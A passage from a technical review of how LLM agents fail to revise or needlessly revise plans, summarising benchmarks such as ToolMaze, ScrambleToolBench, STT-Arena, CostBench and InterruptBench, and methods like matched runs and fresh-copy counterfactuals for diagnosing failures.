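| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search kept more options open but did not stop the agent from choosing traps, whereas looking ahead usually did. The first move also mattered a great deal. The three simpler methods did about equally well when the researchers forced the agent to start correctly, but all three failed when it was forced into a trap. FLARE's remaining failures came mainly from exploring too little or stopping at the wrong time. Once prediction improved, generation became more of a problem.

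These experiments show that an agent that scores one link at a time needs lookahead. They are weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because a model can also think several moves ahead in its written reasoning before it acts. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, an ordinary ReAct agent succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and one with FLARE on 77.8%. But a model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. Many newer models have had this kind of training, so they may already do some of the lookahead that Llama 3.1 8B needed help with.

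### Deciding on one action and taking another

An agent can also make a good decision and then act differently. In *TAPE*, Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026) distinguish planning errors, where the agent intends an action that puts the goal out of reach, from sampling errors, where its action differs from the one it intended. Sampling errors can occur because a model draws each piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations. In one run of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent reasoned that it should move right to push the last box into place, but then moved up.

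Both errors build up over a long task. If each step has a probability p of a planning error and s of a sampling error, the chance of keeping the goal within reach for T steps is

[(1 − p)(1 − sb) + psr]ᵀ

Here b is the chance that departing from a good intention ruins the task, and r is the chance that departing from a bad one rescues it. If p = 0.1, s = 0.05, b = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the agent succeeds at a ten-step task 27% of the time. Its success rate would rise to 35% if all sampling errors were removed, or to 78% if all planning errors were removed instead.

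Jeong and colleagues measured the two errors in Sokoban by using a model to identify the intended move from the agent's written reasoning. A search program then checked whether the agent could still solve the puzzle in its remaining moves. With GPT-4.1 mini, a ReAct agent made planning errors on 50.7% of steps and sampling errors on 8.3%, and solved 5% of the puzzles. Writing a full plan first nearly halved sampling errors, to 4.7%, but reduced planning errors only to 47.7%, and the share of puzzles solved rose to 17%.

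The researchers' own system, TAPE, samples several plans, merges them into a graph and uses a solver to pick a path through it. It then forces the model to output the chosen move. This eliminated sampling errors, reduced planning errors to 36.7% and raised success to 46%. In a separate comparison, letting the plan-first agent choose the best of four plans at each step raised its success only from 20% to 22%. Larger gains seem to require a better way to combine plans and choose among them.

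The planning error rates probably overstate how often the agents chose badly. If TAPE had made independent planning errors on 36.7% of steps, it would have solved about 6% of these puzzles, which take at least six moves (0.633⁶ ≈ 0.06). It solved 46%, so the errors must have clustered in the failed runs. This is probably because every move after a box gets stuck counts as another planning error, even if a sampling error caused the problem. Counting errors only up to the move that puts the goal out of reach would better measure how often an agent chooses badly.

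Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between reasoning and action in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They had Gemma 2 27B repeatedly choose among several buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to use a standard rule that scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. At each turn, the model wrote out the scores and then pressed a button.

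The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time, but it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them (the paper's introduction gives 64%), it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. Random sampling errors would be unlikely to favour already-tried buttons so strongly, so this looks more like a bias in how the model chooses.

Another experiment supports that interpretation. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the model tried only about 6.5 of the buttons on average. When the software made it try every button first, its results came close to the rule's. The model could choose well among buttons it had tried, but it tended not to try new ones.

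The two experiments measured different things, so the 8.3% rate for GPT-4.1 mini doesn't show that the gap has since narrowed. Jeong and colleagues compared the agent's action with its stated move, while Schmied and colleagues compared the action with a calculation. A model could complete that calculation correctly and then choose not to follow it. Neither figure is a good guide to today's strongest models.

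### Choosing experiments

When an agent fails at a research task, it is hard to tell whether it chose poor experiments or coded them badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these causes by dividing the work between two roles. The model under test is the Researcher, which designs experiments and interprets the results but can't run code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments and reports back. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to take the Researcher's place, at least two for each of eight machine-learning tasks, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

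A Researcher's score depends on how much computing time its experiments need. If the expert takes 40 hours of processor time to reach a certain result and the model takes 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it used experiments more efficiently than the best experts. Dividing the work doesn't seem to make models less efficient, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as a Researcher and 0.80 when it did both jobs itself.

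The multiplier combines generation, prediction and choice, but Jaffe and Sherburn also examined the first two separately. For generation, they had a model compare 540 of the Researchers' final submissions with published work. Most of the more efficient runs combined known methods. Neither these submissions nor the human experts' contained a component new to the literature.

To measure prediction, models were asked to estimate the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, measured relative to how much scores usually changed between experiments. Random variation makes an average error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models' errors were roughly halfway between these two values.

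Prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, while the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. More accurate forecasts of scores therefore probably explain only part of the improvement. A Researcher can also choose well by predicting which of two experiments will do better, without predicting either score accurately.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of choice by giving models pairs of AI safety research proposals and comparing their judgements with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. The test also uses the researchers' preferences as its standard, so a model could disagree with them and be right about which project would work.

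TasteVal uses actual results as its standard, but the Researcher sees the outcome of each experiment before designing the next, so the test also measures how well the Researcher learns from results. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for random variation. It also rarely abandoned an idea partway through an experiment, usually cancelling only when the code had a bug. A low multiplier can therefore come from designing poor experiments or from staying with an idea after the results count against it.

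## How are failures to revise a plan measured?

To test whether an agent changes its plan when it should, researchers let it start a task, introduce a disruption at a known step and score what it does next. The disruption might be a broken tool or a new request from the user. Because the researchers know when the new information arrived, they can tell which later actions still rely on the old information.

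*PlanBench* (2022), an early version of this test, told a model about an unexpected change and asked it for a new plan. This tests whether a model can replan when told to, but an agent in the middle of a task also has to notice the change and decide for itself to revise the plan. The test should also use the agent's own plan, unlike the broken-tool cases from Sun and colleagues.

### The matched run

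An agent may score low after a disruption because it failed to revise its plan or because it can't do the task in its new form. To separate the two, an evaluator needs a matched run, in which the agent gets the same information at the start. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks when the user changes the request halfway through. If it succeeds on 42% when it has the final request from the beginning, nearly all its failures come from inability. If it succeeds on 85%, most of them come from having to change course.

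*Revisable by Design* (2026) includes an oracle run, in which a DeepSeek-V3 agent receives the original request and the revision together at the first step. In the other runs, the revision arrives partway through. One agent ignores it, one adds it to the request and carries on, and one undoes everything and starts again. The experiment also counts wasted actions, which the agent takes before the revision and later discards.

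The gap between the two runs can overstate how often an agent fails to revise its plan. By the time of the disruption, the agent has fewer steps left and a longer history to read, and it may have done something it can't undo. An agent that has already bought a non-refundable ticket can revise its plan perfectly and still do worse than one that knew everything from the start. Runs also vary by chance, so the evaluator needs several of each. Most of the larger benchmarks use a weaker comparison, such as the same task with no disruption.

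### Two agents that both succeed

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to collect quotes for eight parts from eight suppliers and email her the total. The agent has entered all eight quotes in a spreadsheet when one supplier writes to say that its price has gone up. Agent A enters the new price, recalculates the total and emails it. Agent B collects all eight quotes again, calculates the total and emails it. Agent C never mentions the supplier's message, adds up the old prices and emails the result.

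| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the new price | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Sent the correct total | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actions after the message | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Valid quotes kept | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Outdated quotes kept | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

If an evaluator scored only success, A and B would tie, even though B threw away seven good quotes. A and C would tie if she scored only the valid work each agent kept. She therefore needs to measure separately whether an agent noticed the problem, whether it recovered, what resources it used to recover, and how much valid work it reused.

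Extra work like B's is sometimes justified under the standard that compares the gain from a change with the effort it takes. For example, if the supplier had written that prices were rising across the industry, checking all eight quotes again might have been worthwhile.

### Tools that fail

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used ToolMaze to test how agents recover from tool failures. The benchmark has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools for jobs such as travel booking and office work. During a task, a tool the agent relies on returns either an error message or output in the right format with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some failures are temporary, which tests whether the agent sensibly keeps its plan and tries the tool again. Others are permanent, which tests whether it changes its plan by finding another route, or stops if there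 isn't one.

The researchers ran each model with a standard prompt, then with one that warned about tool failures and described ways to recover. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the nine models completed with each prompt.

| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompt) | 77% | 71% |
| Temporary, with error message | 49% → 76% | 60% → 65% |
| Permanent, with error message | 27% → 40% | 30% → 43% |
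| Temporary, wrong output | 6% → 28% | 7% → 43% |
| Permanent, wrong output | 6% → 25% | 9% → 34% |

When a tool temporarily gave wrong output, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about six times as many tasks with the warning as without it. The tools and tasks were the same, so the model already had much of the ability it needed but wasn't using it. But the warning also explained how to recover, so noticing the wrong output may account for only part of the gain.

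An agent can hardly overlook a permanent failure that comes with an error message, so a failure to notice can't explain the poor results in these cases. Zhu and colleagues measured recovery separately from success, as the share of runs with a failure in which the agent retried, rerouted or stopped as appropriate. With the warning, the nine models recovered from 81% of temporary failures with an error message but only 38% of permanent ones. Finding another route seems difficult even for an agent that knows it needs one. When the tool silently gave wrong output, the models recovered from about 28% of temporary failures and 18% of permanent ones.

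Some of those silent failures may not be missed revisions. A negative stock count is clearly an error, but an agent has no reason to doubt a plausible wrong price unless something else in its history contradicts it. An evaluator should confirm that the history contained enough evidence of the error before blaming the agent for not revising its plan.

ToolMaze also has a measure of the cost of recovery. If an agent takes c actions from the failure to the end of a successful run, and the fewest possible is c*, then

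recovery cost = 1 − c*/c

In the quotes example, agent A's cost is 1 − 3/3 = 0 and agent B's is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A failed run gets a cost of 1, so the average cost rises whenever the success rate falls, even if the successful runs are as efficient as before. To find out whether one agent recovers more efficiently than another, an evaluator should compare only the runs in which both succeed.

Larger models had a smaller advantage at recovery than at ordinary tasks. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point rise in tasks completed without failures but only a 5-point rise in recovery. The models came from four developers, so differences in training may explain part of this pattern.

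### Tools that swap names

In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Toh, Majumder and colleagues gave 28 working tools meaningless names such as "fn_efc8", so the agent had to learn what each tool did by trial and error. Each episode had five tasks. Between tasks, the software reassigned seven of the names to different tools without telling the agent, so some of what it had learned became out of date.

The researchers counted stale calls, in which the agent uses a tool name for what it did before a swap. The first stale call is unavoidable because it is how the agent discovers the swap, but repeated ones suggest that the agent failed to revise its plan. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes both with and without swaps, and made 2.3 stale calls per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 18 with swaps and made 0.9 stale calls per task. Qwen 3.6 27B completed 11 episodes without swaps but only 5 with them,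 and made 3.7 stale calls per task. In one run, Qwen kept calling a name that had previously searched for files but now returned empty results. Its explanation for the empty results was that the file might have a number in its name.

However, a low count of stale calls can be misleading. GPT-5.4 Mini made almost none, but it also solved almost no tasks, so it had probably gathered too little information about the tools for any of it to be outdated.

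Toh and colleagues also worked out a way to recover with few calls. Suppose the agent has learned that name A reads files, B lists users and C tests a network connection. It calls A to read a file and gets a list of users. B used to list users, so it must now do something else, and the agent tries B next. B tests the connection, as C used to, so the agent tries C, which reads the file. The agent has found the right tool in three calls without testing the other 25 names.

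In the benchmark, the seven names form a single chain, so this method needs at most six extra calls. Each task requires four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is about 71%. The expected cost is therefore

[1 − C(21, 4)/C(28, 4)] × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls per task

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With high reasoning effort, Sonnet 5 spent 31.9 actions per task beyond the five that a solution takes, or 7.5 times the expected cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 23.7, or 5.6 times.

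These ratios overstate how many extra actions revising takes. Both models also took extra actions in episodes without swaps, partly because they were still learning what some tools did. Subtracting those leaves about 20.6 extra actions per task due to swaps for Sonnet 5 and about 18.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is between four and five times the expected number. The method also assumes that the agent identified all 28 tools during the first task, but on average both models had used only 21 or 22 by then.

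The models seem to have missed the shortcut, though. After finding a changed name, Sonnet 5 tried the next name in the chain within three actions only 14% of the time, compared with 11% for picking at random. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the number of completed episodes from 12 of 20 to all 20 but didn't make it follow the chain more often. Sonnet 5 noticed the swaps and looked for the tools again, so the wasted effort looks more like poor deliberation during a revision than a failure to revise.

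### A world that changes

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu et al., 2026) tests agents on 227 tasks in which the simulated world changes partway through, such as when a seat sells out or a road closes. For each task, the researchers had one model write a plan that assumed no change, then ran the plan to confirm that the change made it fail. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent passes these only if it recognises this and tells the user.

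Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 35.4%, compared with 32.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 12.9% for GPT-5.4 mini. Models did well when a resource moved, but much worse when one failure caused others or when two parts of a plan no longer met at the right time and place. In those tasks, an agent has to work out which later steps depend on the one that failed.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring faults. Some agents repeated the calls from their old plan. Others saw that something was wrong but misread the cause, for example by treating a legal restriction as a technical fault. A third group changed the plan but never checked whether the new one had worked. In one run, an agent moved supplies to where they were needed and stopped, although there still weren't enough.

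The researchers also removed the changes and ran four models on the static tasks. All four did better, and their ranking changed considerably. This shows that the changes made the tasks harder, but not that the agents failed to revise their plans. The obvious plan works in the static version, whereas the changed world may require a more difficult one. A matched run would control for this difference by putting the agent in the changed world from the start. The models probably failed some tasks because they were unable to solve them, since even with eight attempts at each task, the best model solved fewer than half.

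Success and efficiency can also improve separately. Hui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on recorded runs of similar tasks. Removing blind retries and other faults from those runs raised the trained model's success rate only from 23.1% to 25.1%, but cut its average number of tool calls from 32.7 to 15.3.

### Prices that change

*CostBench* (2025), by Qian, Su and colleagues, has agents plan parts of a trip using tools that each have a price. Some tools do several steps at once, so the agent has to compare many sequences to find the cheapest. The main score is the share of runs that follow the cheapest sequence exactly. Partway through, the researchers change the conditions. They tell the agent if they ban a tool or change the user's preferences, but not if they change prices or remove some of the multi-step tools. After an unannounced change, the agent still sees the updated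 state and the price of each call.

With no disruption, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 83.7%. A silent price change lowered GPT-5's score by about 20 percentage points and Gemini's by almost 40, while banning a tool lowered each score by only about 5 to 10 points. Yet the price changes required smaller revisions, altering the cheapest sequence by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for a banned tool. Qian and colleagues suggest that silent changes are harder because the agent has to detect them before it can replan.

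The undisrupted tasks support this explanation. Their prices are random, so GPT-5 could plan with unfamiliar prices, and it has fewer steps left to plan when prices change partway through a task. Unless the new prices are unusually hard to plan with, inability to plan is unlikely to explain a 20-point drop.

But the lack of notice can't be the whole explanation, because removing tools without notice had no consistent effect. Removing tools leaves the agent fewer sequences to compare, whereas changing prices requires it to recalculate the cost of every sequence. The score also counts an agent as failing if it completes the task with a slightly more expensive sequence, although Bratman and colleagues would see no fault in keeping a plan when the saving is too small to justify the deliberation.

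### A user who changes the request

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes InterruptBench, a benchmark adapted from 165 web tasks involving shopping, maps, forums and software projects. The researchers rewrote each request so that it lacked a detail, contained a mistake or included an unwanted condition. A later message from the user added the detail, corrected the mistake or withdrew the condition. The researchers ran the agent on the rewritten request to the end, then replayed that run and inserted the message 60% of the way through, so the agent had to deal with the results of its own earlier actions.

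The table shows how often two of the six models satisfied the final request, calculated from the paper's counts. In the comparison run, the agent never received the message.

| Type of message | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with message | Claude Sonnet 4.5, without → with message |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | 13% → 55% | 13% → 44% |
| Corrects a mistake | 2% → 54% | 4% → 41% |
| Withdraws a condition | 30% → 52% | 26% → 39% |

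Both models clearly used the messages, but the comparison can't show how much receiving them late lowered the scores. A score of 55% could be close to the best that Opus 4.5 can do on these tasks, or far below it. Giving the agent the benchmark's original task would be a proper control, because that task has the same meaning as the rewritten request and the message together.

The researchers intended every message to be essential, but Opus 4.5 satisfied 30% of the final requests in the last row without the message. The unwanted condition probably made no difference to the answer in those cases, so those cases are weak tests of revision.

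An agent can acknowledge a change to its task without redoing the step it affects. In one failed run, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, and named a different starting point after the agent had already entered one on the map site. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported the difference in times for the wrong journey.

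If agents had trouble undoing earlier work, a later message should lower their success rate more, because more of the run would depend on the old request. Sonnet 4.5's results fit this pattern slightly. It succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through the run and on 42% when it came 80% of the way through. Opus 4.5's success rate instead rose from 47% to 57%. With 165 tasks, chance could explain much of either difference.

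Zou and colleagues infer that successful agents often reuse their earlier work, because successful runs with the message took only a few more actions than successful runs without it. The evidence is weak because it comes only from tasks that the agent could complete without the message. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) measures reuse more directly by counting the parts of a task that an agent repeats.

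### Testing for needless revision

Nearly all of these disruptions require a response, so an agent that started over after every one could do well if it had enough steps. To detect needless revision, an evaluator also needs disruptions that don't require a change to the plan, such as a price change at a hotel the agent hasn't booked.

Toh and colleagues did something similar by making 15% of valid tool calls time out at random. A timeout isn't evidence of what a tool does, so an agent shouldn't abandon a correct belief about the tool because of one. Sonnet 5 repeated the call immediately after 72% of timeouts, while GPT-OSS 20B never did. But Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated only 13% of timed-out calls immediately and 19% at any point, yet completed 17 of 20 episodes. An agent that is still exploring can reasonably try a different tool first, so failing to retry suggests needless revision only if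 the agent had already decided what the tool did.

A clearer case comes from runs in which agents could keep notes on the tools. Before its third task in one episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the tool names might have changed again and decided to clear its notes on them. Only a quarter of the names changed at a time, so most of the discarded notes were probably still correct, though Toh and colleagues present the decision as careful memory management.

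When Toh and colleagues combined the timeouts and swaps with a limit on the number of steps, Sonnet 5 repeated even more of its timed-out calls (84%), but its stale calls more than doubled, to 5.3 per task. An agent that has learned to retry after an error may take longer to detect that a tool has actually changed.

### Clinging to an answer and yielding to criticism

The most controlled evidence that one model can make both errors comes from simple questions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and told it that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Gemma could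 see its first answer in half the conditions, and in the other half they replaced the answer with "xx". They asked 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

Gemma changed its earlier answer 13% of the time when it could see that answer and 33% of the time when it couldn't. With opposing advice, the rates were 39% and 85%. To check whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer, the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one in a separate task about even numbers. Gemma corrected the wrong answer 75% of the time, so it was still reading the question.

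They then told Gemma that the visible answer had come from another model. The effect disappeared, and the answer changed in 33% of cases when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden. If anything, another model's answer should have influenced Gemma more than its own, because it would have been new evidence. The question and advice were the same, so presenting the answer as Gemma's own was what made Gemma stick with it. This bears on the objection that a language model has no plan to revise because it chooses afresh at every step.

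Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. A fall that large would take the model in this example to about 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence by only about 1.1 times the right amount. The clearest needless revisions came after opposing advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is worthless. With its answer hidden, Gemma still switched more often than not unless it had been at least 77% confident.

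GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck with answers they could see, and GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice. The researchers couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and a choice between two latitudes is far simpler than a plan whose steps depend on each other. The results for Sonnet 5 suggest that newer agents still have to trade persistence against flexibility, but Toh and colleagues did not test whether an agent holds on to a belief because the belief was its own.

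### Are announced disruptions too easy?

One objection to these tests is that an error message or a note from the user reveals where the problem is, while in ordinary work the first sign of trouble may be one odd number in a long table. Results from ToolMaze and CostBench support this objection. In ToolMaze, recovery was 37 percentage points lower on average when a tool gave wrong output than when it gave an error message, even though the prompt included a warning that tools might fail. Without that warning, an agent in a job where tools rarely fail would probably notice wrong output even less often. Scores from tests with announced disruptions are therefore better evidence of how well agents replan than of how often they notice that they need to replan.

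However, a strong agent can sometimes handle unannounced changes. Sonnet 5 completed every episode of ScrambleToolBench in which tool names were swapped without notice, probably because a tool that lists users when it should read a file plainly contradicts what the agent believes. How clearly the results conflict with the plan may matter more than whether the change is announced.

Artificial tests can also be harder than ordinary work. Few real tools have meaningless names, and even fewer swap names between tasks. Real users can often explain what has changed, and performance on STT-Arena fell when Hui and colleagues removed the simulated user.

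An evaluator could measure the effect of announcing a change by making the same change at the same step in two runs and announcing it in only one. None of the comparisons above quite does this. In ToolMaze, for example, a tool that returns an error leaves the agent without a result to use, while one that returns a wrong number lets it continue, so the two failures differ in more than whether the agent is warned.

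## Can changing the run show which failure occurred?

A matched run restarts the task with the new information included. An evaluator can also go back to a point in a failed run, change what the model sees there and let the run continue. This can show whether the agent's history caused the failure, but the evaluator needs extra controls to show that the old plan was the part of the history that caused it.

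### A fresh copy at the same point

In the second run from Paris to Lyon, the 15:00 train sold out, but the agent still emailed an itinerary that listed it. Suppose an evaluator restores the website, the bookings and the outbox to how they were just before that email. She lets the original agent continue with its full history. She also starts a fresh copy of the same model with the user's request and a brief that gives the current state and every fact the agent had learned, but not its plan or reasoning. She runs each version 20 times. The table gives invented results and what each would suggest.

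| Original agent succeeds | Fresh copy succeeds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | Something in the history causes the failure |
| 30% | 35% | The model deliberates poorly or can't do the task |
| 85% | 85% | The original failure was bad luck |
| 60% | 30% | The brief left out something the agent needed |

When only the fresh copy does well, the model can finish the task from that point, so something in the history is interfering. When both do badly, the model goes wrong even without an old plan. The evaluator could then ask it to list the options and compare them again. If that helps without any new facts, the model had deliberated poorly; otherwise, it may lack the ability.

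A gap between the two versions can have causes other than the old plan. The fresh copy has a much shorter context, without the agent's earlier mistakes. The brief also puts "sold out" in a short list, where it is harder to miss than on a crowded web page. But the brief may leave out information, such as the user's passing remark that she hates changing trains.

The evaluator can test the plan by giving another fresh copy of the agent the same brief with the old plan added. If the success rate falls from 85% to 40%, the plan is the likely cause. If it stays near 85%, the cause is probably something else in the history.

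One continuation of each version would prove little, because even if both versions succeeded half the time, the fresh copy would be the only one to succeed in a quarter of pairs. With 20 continuations of each, a gap as large as the one between 30% and 85% success would arise by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons.

### Restoring a failed run

The comparison also depends on restoring the situation accurately. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that researchers who blame an agent's history for a failure should continue the run from a saved state with only the history changed, and measure how well the restored state reproduces the original run.

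They tested this with a fixed script in place of a model, in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

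Agreement between copies is therefore poor evidence that they match the run that failed. Comparing both versions is still fair if they start from the same restored copy, but the result may not explain the original failure. The final outcome never changed in this experiment because the script kept retrying failed calls, but a model might react to a failed call by changing its plan.

Models that run on a provider's servers also add randomness. In a very small test of one such model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed and got a different reply every time. Some failures also disappear when researchers run the agent again without changing anything. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by replaying failed runs, describes three failures that had looked systematic, but the agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of unchanged replays.

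### Which earlier results survive a change?

Chowdhury's *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* reports the closest published test to the fresh-copy comparison. In 120 GPT-5 runs on STT-Arena, the agent had completed part of a task when the request changed. It passed 11% of the time whether it started over or kept both the completed work and its full message history. It passed 52% of the time when it kept the completed work but software replaced the history with a statement of what was done and what remained.

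The model could evidently do many of these tasks, and something about the long history stopped it. But the result doesn't show that the old plan was the cause. An agent that starts over presumably has no old plan in its context either, and it did no better than the one with the full history. Telling the agent what remained may have helped a great deal, because working that out is a large part of revising a plan.

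Most of the study concerns how an agent should decide, when a request changes, whether to keep each earlier result, patch it with little extra work or discard it. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews as well, all three results are still good. If she no longer wants fancy hotels, the agent drops the rating filter and patches the ranking step that comes next. If she would rather stay near the airport, the location filter and everything after it are out of date.

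A judge that examines only the rating filter will get this last case wrong. The step looks fine because the user hasn't changed her mind about ratings, but it filtered a list of hotels in the wrong place. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can avoid this problem if it examines only one step. Suppose the user changes the location in two runs with the same rating filter. In one run, the filter was applied to a list that didn't depend on location, so its result is still valid. In the other, the list depended on the old location, so the result is stale. The step itself looks identical in both runs, so the rule must give the same answer for both. Answering "keep" reuses a stale result in one run, while answering "patch" or "discard" wastes valid work in the other.

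The next experiment separated missing information from unreliable reasoning by giving models different amounts of help with 188 small artificial plans:

- Step alone: the model sees the condition that governs the step and whether the user changed it.
- Step and inputs: the model also sees whether each result that the step used is still valid. Chowdhury proves that this is enough information to decide correctly.
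- One question: the model only identifies what the user changed, and ordinary software traces the effects through the plan.

The table shows how much of the possible saving over a full restart each model achieved. The number in brackets is how many stale results the model wrongly reused.

| Model | Step alone | Step and inputs | One question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% (30) | 52% (2) | 100% (0) |
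| GPT-4o mini | 0% (0) | 60% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% (1) | 15% (0) | 100% (0) |

Telling GPT-4o about a step's inputs nearly doubled the work it saved and almost stopped it from reusing stale results, so missing information explains many of its original mistakes. Even with all the information it needed, it still failed to save almost half the work it could have, which looks like poor deliberation. With the extra information, GPT-4o mini saved far more work but reused 17 stale results, up from none.

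All three models scored perfectly when they only had to say what had changed, so they understood the new request but failed to work out its consequences for each step. An evaluator could use the same method on a failed run. If an agent changed its train but left a hotel booking in place, the evaluator could tell it which bookings depended on the train and see whether it then cancels the hotel.

The share of the possible saving that a step-by-step judge achieves depends on the task. On CostBench, where the best policy cost 43% less than restarting, GPT-4o judging one step at a time achieved 44%. On STT-Arena it achieved 98.5%, but it kept one stale result and so gave a wrong answer. All the judges were older models, and Chowdhury generated the changes of mind from templates and paraphrases instead of collecting them from users. The method also needs a reliable record of which steps depend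 on which, and it can't undo an action such as a payment.

### When the history and the world disagree

Showing a model an error-free history of its work helps only if that history is true. On AgentCE-Bench, the planning benchmark that Pakhomov and colleagues used, models did worse when the researchers rewrote the history to hide an error that was still there. In a second experiment, the same team varied the history and the world separately.

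The experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. GPT-5.5 worked on each of 65 tasks until it first changed some data in an app, and the researchers paused the run there. They edited the app's reply to report either success or failure, and independently set the database to its state before or after the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from every combination, for a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the task.

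| | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |

A report of success lowered the completion rate by 17 percentage points when it was false and raised it by 10 when it was true. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models. In six of the eight models overall, the effect of the reply clearly depended on the database in this way. However, the replies differed in more than their truth, because the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a confirmation.

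The false failure messages also led to duplicate records. In the 40 tasks where the original change had added a record to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same record again in 51% of continuations after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a truthful success message. Trying again was sensible given the failure message in the history, though an evaluator who saw only the duplicate might call it poor deliberation.

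An agent's history can differ from the actual state of its environment even when no one has edited either. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 ordinary AgentCE-Bench runs, but in 393 of these the environment still held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed entering.

For the fresh-copy comparison, the evaluator should therefore write the brief from the actual state of the website and bookings, not from the agent's account of them. If the brief repeated the agent's mistaken belief that it had bought the 15:00 ticket, the fresh copy would email the wrong itinerary too, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the old plan had made no difference.

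A truthful brief can also raise success by giving the agent the answer. On AgentCE-Bench, a full note that named the error and gave the correct value raised success by 16.5 points, and a note with only the correct value raised it by 11.7, so the correct value accounted for much of the gain. The evaluator can control for this by adding the same brief to the end of the original agent's history. Both versions then have the same facts in the same form, and only one has the rest of the history.

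### Does seeing past errors cause new ones?

An agent's history can lower its performance even when it has no plan to revise. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received a word and added its number to a running total. The task requires no planning because the model is told what to do on each turn.

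Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect, so context length alone did little harm. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The paper calls this self-conditioning and suggests that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

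Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have avoided it because of their reinforcement learning, or because they worked out each turn without looking back at earlier answers. Removing older turns from the context also helped models without this kind of reasoning. So in the Lyon example, a fresh copy could beat the original agent just because its context contains fewer mistakes.

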